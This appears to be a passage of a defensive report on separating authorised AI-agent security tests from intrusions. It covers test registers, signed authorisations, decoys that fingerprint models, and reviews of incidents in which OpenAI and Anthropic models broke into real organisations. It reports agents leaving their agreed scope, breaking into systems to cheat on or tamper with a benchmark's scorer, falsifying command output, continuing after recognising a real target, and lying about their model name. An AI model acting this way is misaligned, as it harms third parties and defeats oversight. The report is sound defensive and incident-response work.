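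During an authorised AI-driven test, an operations centre could see attacks on several machines within the same minute, which might look like a coordinated intrusion. If it investigates every alert separately, the red team's contact may get dozens of calls about one test. The centre can save time by grouping alerts with the same source, target and register entry. An alert caused by an intruder could end up in the group, so software should still compare each alert with the agent's command log.

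Agents also run for longer hours than their supervisors work. The ECB expects a control team lead to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on a test during the 14 or 15 weeks of simulated attacks. GitLab's red team tries not to disturb on-call staff outside working hours, whereas an agent can run all weekend if nobody stops it.

Commercial testing agents can make coordination harder. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one called AWS Security Agent, which lets a customer run five tests at once. Most tests finish within 16 hours. Customers can't schedule a test or see its plan in advance, because the agent decides what to do as it explores, but they can watch its logs and stop it. AWS warns that tests may set off monitoring alerts. The agent doesn't connect to customers' security tools, so someone has to tell the operations centre that a test has started.

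### Agents that leave the agreed target

An agent may also drift from its planned target by following a web redirect or looking up a hostname that leads to a machine outside the test's scope. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) calls this problem common.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cross a stated boundary. Its 30 tasks could be completed only by doing something the agent's instructions prohibited. In one, the agent had an ordinary user's login to a helpdesk and had to check whether that user could read a restricted ticket. It was allowed to request the ticket but not to change its owner. An internal address let the agent assign the ticket to itself and then read it.

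Across eight models, the agents broke the rules in 13% to 66% of runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, where an agent can often reach its goal without breaking the rules. More capable models didn't necessarily break the rules more often. Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate on the unrestricted tasks was 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and its rate of staying within scope was about 36 points higher.

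The helpdesk task would be difficult for an operations centre to judge. The source, target, login and time could all match the register, and only the request to change the ticket's owner would be unauthorised.

A tester can also approve a change of scope without realising it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a session in which a model suggested attacking a network outside the agreed scope, and the tester chose that option. The model treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope. If the centre had called the tester, she could truthfully have said she approved the attack. In another session, a model found an excluded network and tested it without asking.

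*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. An operations centre would not have found the maintainer on a list of approved targets.

### From alert to decision

The bank's analyst could handle the alert on the payments test server in five steps:

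1. **Contain urgent harm.** Block the connection from 10.20.9.8 if the attack could expose data, damage the server or spread. The analyst doesn't need to know who is responsible first.
2. **Look for a matching test and model session.** Compare the source, target and time with the register, then look for the same command in agent 7's log and the model request that produced it.
3. **Confirm through a separate channel.** Phone the control team on a number from the staff directory.
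4. **Compare the action with the written scope.** Check what the agent did as well as where it did it.
5. **Release or escalate.** Lift the block if everything agrees. Otherwise, start the normal response to an intrusion.

Blocking a test server delays the red team by perhaps an hour. If customers are using a production server, the analyst should block the single source instead of shutting the server down. This also avoids the kind of disruption where the ECB would want a control team to step in.

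The phone call should not rely on accounts that the attacker may control. If an intruder has taken over employee 4127's account, the intruder could answer a chat message asking "is this you?" with a reassuring reply. GitLab's rules let its red team try to break into staff accounts on Slack, its chat system, and a real attacker could do the same. The red team's promise not to mislead incident responders through its members' own accounts does not bind an intruder.

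Different findings lead to different outcomes:

| What the analyst finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| P-31, the command log and the phone call all match, and the action is allowed | The authorised test | Lift the block and close the alert under P-31 |
| Everything matches, but the agent changed a customer's record | An agent or tester outside the agreed scope | Stop agent 7, keep the block and tell the head of payments |
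| P-31 matches, but agent 7's log has no such command | Someone else using the machine, or a logging fault | Disconnect the machine, preserve its logs and escalate |
| P-31 and the log match, but employee 4127 says she didn't start the agent | A stolen account | End her sessions, disable the agent's service account, and alert the provider |
| The register has no matching test | An attack, or a test that nobody registered | Treat it as hostile |
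| P-31 matches, but nobody answers the phone within ten minutes | Still unknown | Stop agent 7, keep the block and escalate |

Stopping agent 7 can also provide evidence. If the connections continue, either somebody else is making them or the agent left another program running. If they end, the agent was probably responsible, although an intruder might have noticed the shutdown and stopped too, or might have been controlling the agent.

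### What a match proves

P-31 covers six of the week's 168 hours. An intruder who didn't know about the test and attacked at a random time would have a 6 in 168 chance, or about 3.6%, of choosing one of those hours. An authorised test should always fall within them. The matching time is therefore 28 times as likely if the activity belongs to the test than if it comes from this intruder:

likelihood ratio = 100% ÷ 3.6% ≈ 28

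The ratio would be lower if intruders prefer weekend nights, when fewer people are watching.

Suppose the intruder has stolen employee 4127's account. The intruder can read P-31 in her files and wait until 10 p.m. on Friday, so the match is equally likely in a test or an attack, and the ratio falls to one. The bank should limit who can read the register, but the analyst still needs the phone call, because an intruder with the tester's account may be able to match everything else.

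If no registered test matches the activity, the analyst should treat it as hostile. Another department may have forgotten to register a test, but waiting for that department to come forward would give a real attacker more time.

This rule also works for secret tests. The control team can keep those in a separate register that analysts can't see. Analysts then find no match and respond as if the attack were real, while the control team watches and steps in if necessary.

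### Markers on test traffic

Red teams can mark their traffic to make it easier to recognise. Some markers are much easier to copy than others:

| Marker | What it proves | Could an intruder copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed source address | The connection came through a particular machine or gateway | Yes, by taking over that machine or using the same gateway |
| Test number in the request | The sender knew the number | Yes, after seeing one marked request |
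| Signed request | Someone with the test's private key signed it | Not by watching, but a thief could steal the key or control the agent |
| File with a secret code, left on the target | Whoever left it knew a code that the control team already had | Yes, after finding the file |
| Matching entry in the command log | The agent's machine recorded that command | Only by controlling the agent or its log |

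A label on test traffic can save time when everyone is honest, but an intruder could also write "authorised red team, P-31" in every web request. The label could go in the user-agent string, a short description of itself that a program sends with web requests. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, note that bots can easily fake this string and change their network addresses.

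A signature is more useful if it covers the target, the time and a single-use number, so that an intruder can't reuse a copied request. But some attack traffic has no room for a signature. A port scan, which checks what services a machine offers, usually consists of network messages that carry almost no data.

The bank can also sign the permission itself. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a signed authorisation that the testing software checks before each action. The authorisation specifies the client, the tester, the targets, the most intrusive action allowed, and the start and end times. The agent can narrow this scope but can't widen it, and the client can revoke the authorisation.

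The current design uses HMAC, a type of signature that anyone with the shared secret can make. A valid signature therefore doesn't prove whether the client or the tester signed the permission. The paper recommends replacing HMAC with a key pair in which only the client has the private key, which would stop the tester from forging the client's permission.

Before a test, AWS Security Agent checks that the customer controls the website, using a code in the site's domain records or on the site. AWS also blocks requests to addresses outside the approved list and ends a customer's tests if it detects abuse. But IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reported that a researcher had manipulated the ownership check and got the agent to test websites the user didn't control.

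Obvious markers also spoil a realistic exercise, because the defenders could search for them. GitLab's *How the Red Team Operates* describes how its red team tries to leave the same sort of traces as a real intruder. GitLab's incident responders agree not to watch the red team's laptops and private projects for early clues. The bank could instead use a marker that only the control team can check. For example, the agent could put a code that looks like an ordinary session number in its web requests and give the control team the key to recognise it.

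### Recognising an AI agent from its behaviour

Researchers have also tried to identify AI agents that carry no marker. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle and colleagues sent six web-browsing agents to specially built websites and recorded details of their network connections, web requests and browsers. They could distinguish every agent from people and from the other agents, even though some got past all the anti-bot defences tested. Attempts to hide often made the agents easier to detect.

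Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, studied how seven agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse while booking flights, shopping and using a forum. These habits identified all seven as AI agents, while bot detection from the internet security company Cloudflare caught one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a similar classifier that uses data from 30 human participants and three traditional web crawlers for comparison. The crawlers produced no typing or mouse data, and neither would an attacking agent that sends commands straight to a server.

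A decoy system can collect better evidence because ordinary staff have no reason to use it. *Honeyval* (2026) found that decoys run by a language model kept hacking agents busy about 2.6 times as long as simple rule-based ones. The extra time lets defenders learn more about the attackers' methods and goals.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys designed to identify the attacker's model. One appears to hold the login keys for electricity substations. To get them, an agent has to state which model it uses and write several short documents, such as an entry for an operator's log. The decoy identifies the model by the first believable name the agent gives. If the agent gives no believable name, the decoy compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

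On two decoys that used both methods, this approach identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with 36% to 54% for writing style alone. In a smaller comparison, agents gave their real model in 14 of 15 runs when the decoy required a name as a normal part of connecting, and in none of 30 when the request was a hidden instruction planted in the service.

Another decoy tried to identify the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. It left one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness would time out. It also leaked fake passwords and checked which ones came back altered, because some harnesses hide parts of passwords from the model. The decoy picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

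Attackers can interfere with these methods by telling their model to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models this instruction, the models complied in 92% of runs. Identifying models by their stated name fell from 95% to 8% accuracy, while identifying them by writing style was still 77% accurate. Ignoring stated names for which the decoy had no writing samples raised the accuracy of the two methods combined to 79%. This defence worked because none of the false names belonged to models in the sample collection, so an attacker who used the name of a model in the collection could still fool the decoy.

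Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a testing agent, Rouxii, that correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues to look for, and in 19% when they did not.

### Why detecting an AI doesn't show who authorised it

In the same study, many of the best commercial models refused to carry out the attacks, so Pasquini and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 through a cyber access programme. Using decoys, they identified the model correctly in 95% of runs. But its name, harness and writing style don't show whether its user has approval, because an outsider with a stolen account would leave the same evidence.

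Identifying the model can still help if the bank knows what its red team uses. Suppose the team uses only Claude Opus 5, so a decoy names a different model in 5% of its runs. Suppose also that it names a different model in 80% of intruders' runs. A different model would then multiply the odds of an intrusion by 16:

different model: 80% ÷ 5% = 16

Claude Opus 5: 20% ÷ 95% ≈ 0.2

Finding Claude Opus 5 would cut the odds of an intrusion to about a fifth of what they were. It would not help the analyst tell the red team from someone who had stolen its access, because both would be using the same model.

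AI activity alone is even weaker evidence, because ordinary employees use agents too. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reported that AI-related alerts in security operations centres rose 685% between February and June 2026. Only 5.8% turned out to be real security risks, so a bank that treated every agent as an attacker would spend most of its time investigating its own staff.

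### Whether to tell the operations centre in advance

The ECB keeps the blue team uninformed because a bank can't learn how its defenders would respond to a surprise attack if they know about the test. A bank that improperly reveals details to the blue team may not receive the official attestation that it completed the test.

In Lin and colleagues' university test, the IT staff knew about the test in advance and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. The results therefore show what the agents could find, but not whether the university would have caught them. Advance notice also made the test safer. A researcher watched each agent while an IT employee watched the network, and the researchers could stop the agent's program, shut down its machine or disconnect it. None of the agents went outside the agreed scope.

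Advance notice also creates a security risk. If analysts hear that the red team will be attacking the payments server all weekend, they may dismiss a real attack on it as part of the test. An intruder who knows about the test could exploit this. Giving analysts the test's exact source and actions, instead of a general warning, makes the mistake less likely.

For most agent runs, the case for telling the centre seems stronger. The bank learns little about its defenders from a nightly check of repaired flaws, and unexplained alerts every night would waste their time. The first few runs of a new agent also deserve close supervision, because nobody yet knows how well it stays within scope. OpenAI recommends keeping such work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and AWS recommends testing on a pre-production copy.

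The bank could then run a few unannounced tests each year with agents that have already behaved well. The analysts would not be told about the tests, but someone from the control team would have to be on call whenever an agent was running and should be able to stop it without asking the red team. TrustedSec's *Red Team Engagement Guide* advises deciding beforehand whether a tester may continue after being caught and telling only the people who need to know.

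A test can also start in secret and become open later. If the defenders catch the agent on the first night, the bank knows they can detect it and can use the remaining time for training. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows a limited form of this, in which attackers and defenders work together before the test ends.

After a secret test, the defenders can find out what they missed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests searching all the bank's logs for each step of the attack to find recorded activity that nobody noticed. Human testers have to write down their steps as they go, but an AI agent's command log already contains them with exact times, so the bank can search for thousands of steps automatically.

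## When one organisation's authorised test reaches another's systems

A bank's control team can explain a suspicious connection made by the bank's own testers. Hugging Face's security staff had no such team to ask in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into the company's production systems as part of a test at OpenAI. OpenAI hadn't yet realised that its test had reached another company.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to find out the most they could do. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

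### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company's anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model on a private machine.

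After reading the news, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. The other OpenAI dates below come from the company's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network; responders trace it to the evaluation and let the run continue |
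| 5–7 July | | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it and resume cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into production systems over a weekend, and staff detect and stop them | The evaluation continues |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, operator unknown | |
| 19 July | | An alert about unusual account activity leads responders to the evaluation, and they begin stopping it |
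| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and contacts the company |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The credentials linked OpenAI's findings to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had found them among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform. When the responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

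The matching credentials alone didn't prove that the two companies were investigating the same attack. The agents had used some Hugging Face credentials already exposed online, and a second attacker could have found those too. The outside account had the same weakness, because its login details were also public. The hostname was better evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use an internal OpenAI server. If someone at Hugging Face had recognised it earlier, the company could have called OpenAI before 20 July.

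### The 17,600 recovered actions

Hugging Face followed on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face also published an accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, which gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

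That count covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of these actions failed. The count also includes work the agents did on an outside machine before they got into Hugging Face.

Much of the evidence came from that machine. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it and matched them with records from their own servers. A company with only its own records would probably have reconstructed less of the intrusion.

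The actions span about 107.8 hours, which gives an average rate of:

17,613 ÷ 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

The real pace varied a lot, with a peak on the third day.

Even with these logs, Hugging Face could only infer what the agents were trying to do, and it concluded that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI also had the models' written reasoning, which outside investigators later used to find out why agents had joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents did want the solutions, as Hugging Face had concluded.

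### Early alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled July's service failure didn't know how significant the message board was.

Responders correctly worked out that the scanning came from an OpenAI evaluation, and on 27 June the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. But the agents were already doing things that the evaluation was never meant to include. A bank's analyst could make the same mistake by closing an alert as soon as the red team says "that's ours", without checking what the agent did.

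The delay also mattered to OpenAI. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems by 13 July, but the agents were still running and went on attacking OpenAI's research network. They gained administrator access to part of it on 19 July. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the attack on the 13th, OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation six days earlier.

### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

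OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. It supported this in four ways:

- **Classifiers.** Based on its evaluations of the classifiers that screen customers' use, OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe.
- **Instructions and harness.** OpenAI built a new test of how often models attack infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with a production harness and system prompt.
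- **Auto-review.** OpenAI ran its reviewing agent on a set of recorded sessions from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.
- **Reasoning monitors.** These programs read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

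The classifier result is the least useful for telling authorised from unauthorised work. ExploitGym requires exploits, so a classifier that flags them would also flag a model doing what OpenAI wanted. Providers relax such classifiers for approved attack work, so the result is less relevant to a Daybreak Red customer.

Auto-review fits the problem better because it judges whether a particular action goes too far. But OpenAI tested it on sessions already known to be bad and gave no false-alarm rate. The claim about the reasoning monitors needs similar caution, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident for its investigation, with the benefit of hindsight. Axelsson's worry about intrusion detectors tested on familiar data applies here, because a monitor may do well on this incident and miss one that looks different.

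The lower rate of attacks under production instructions is good evidence that the set-up affects what models do, but it isn't evidence of detection.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

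If OpenAI meets both targets, a serious alert should lead to a pause within an hour. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert at 12:03 and the first steps to stop the evaluation at 17:37. At the average rate in Hugging Face's records, agents could take about 910 actions in that time, compared with 163 in an hour.

The new rule also means that a serious alert should stop the evaluation unless somebody can show that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The change will help only if responders don't treat "it's our evaluation" as proof of a false alarm.

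OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once and adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them.

### The outside assessment

Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the team spent six days at OpenAI.

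Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5%.

An investigator can't always trust an agent's transcript, because agents deliberately falsified a command's output in more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The examples the team saw were experiments that were easy to notice, and it found no case in which an agent edited the original record. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use. The two statements may refer to different logs. In either case, an investigator should compare the transcript with records that the agent can't reach, such as those of the target server.

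The assessment doesn't confirm OpenAI's claims about its safeguards, which OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out, along with the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and took no payment. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

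### How safeguards blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to analyse, so it gave the work to AI agents. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and exploits. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

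The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. It says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. The attackers' data, including the stolen credentials, also stayed inside the company.

This is Hugging Face's account, and the company doesn't name the providers or say how many requests were blocked. The account is still believable because an investigator's prompt can contain the same exploit as an attacker's. Sophos notes the irony that people had expected attackers to use open-weight models and defenders to use the leading commercial ones.

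Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to check it before an incident. It didn't argue for removing the safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) says it brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the incident. Earlier approval might have helped, but approved users still have some requests blocked. Applying during the attack would probably have taken too long. Even Anthropic's current target for its lowest tier is two days, nearly as long as the weekend intrusion.

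### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own past evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

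The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises involving the outside security laboratory Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it with access.

In the most serious case, a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

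| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | The target, whose staff stopped the intrusion | The model's developer, in a review of old transcripts |
| Time before the developer knew | 7 to 9 days after the break-in | 12 to 17 weeks for the earliest incident, in April |
| How the target learned whose model it was | A call from OpenAI on the day it found the credentials | A notice from Anthropic three days after it found the incidents |
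| How the models reached the internet | By getting past OpenAI's controls | Through a connection left open by mistake |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, and without the review, all three might never have found out. As of 30 July, Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

The three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random sample of 10,000 runs instead, it would have had about a 36% chance of finding any of the six, so searching every run was worthwhile. In September, Security Arsenal (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. July's review either missed that incident or didn't cover it.

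Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't describe a test of this claim in its disclosure.

### Why permission doesn't carry over

OpenAI could authorise its models to attack systems it had set up for the test, but only Hugging Face could give permission to break into Hugging Face's servers. A bank that wants to test a supplier's server likewise needs the supplier's permission.

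An agent may be able to log in with a credential it found on the internet, but the person who accidentally exposed that credential hasn't agreed to a test. A mistaken belief doesn't create permission either. Claude may have treated the real companies as part of the exercise, but they hadn't agreed to be tested.

Schneier asked why the US government wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who considers the law unclear because the offence requires someone to hack a system knowingly. A court might accept that OpenAI didn't intend the intrusion, but the access would still be unauthorised.

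Hugging Face was right to remove the agents and report the incident to the police before it knew who was responsible. Even if OpenAI had called during the attack to say that it was only a test, Hugging Face would still have been right to keep the agents out.

### Emergency contacts

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch by 17 July but didn't connect the cases until 20 July. To do so, they needed evidence to compare as well as a way to reach each other.

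A defender that finds an unknown agent could send each large provider the times of the attack, the addresses and hostnames involved, and the names of any outside accounts the agent used. It could send hashes of stolen credentials, so that a provider could look for matches without learning the credentials themselves. An agreed format and a contact available at all hours would make this much faster than an ordinary support request.

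Providers also need a way to contact affected organisations, as Anthropic found with the third one. Large companies could exchange contact details with providers in advance, but an agent might attack a small business that has no security team. The provider may then have to reach the business through its hosting company.

Both sides should call back on a number they already have, since an intruder could pose as a provider and ask the defenders to stand down.

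### Tracing model sessions

A provider that receives such a request has to find the matching sessions quickly. It needs searchable records of the commands its models issued and the addresses they contacted. The search must include the provider's own training and evaluations. In July, a search of approved customers' accounts alone would have found nothing, because no customer was involved.

Outside services can hide the connection between a test and the organisation running it. The agents worked through another company's machine, so the address Hugging Face saw wouldn't necessarily lead to OpenAI. Zero data retention would make it even harder to search customers' sessions, although a customer that keeps its own logs could search them itself.

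The provider can help without naming a customer. It could confirm a match, stop the session and keep the records for investigators.

Tracing seems the most valuable of these measures for a case like July's, since an early match would have protected both companies. It is also the hardest to arrange, because competing providers would have to answer each other's customers promptly and sometimes admit that their own test was to blame.

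### Access for incident responders

A company can get its responders approved for defensive access before an incident. It should then test that access on material from a past incident, because the model may still refuse to analyse real logs. The responders' accounts should be separate from the company's ordinary login system, which an intruder may control.

An open-weight model on the company's own machines is a sensible backup, but it needs hardware and people who know how to run it, which a school or small hospital may not have. After the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Smaller organisations could share a response team that already has the approved access and the backup model.
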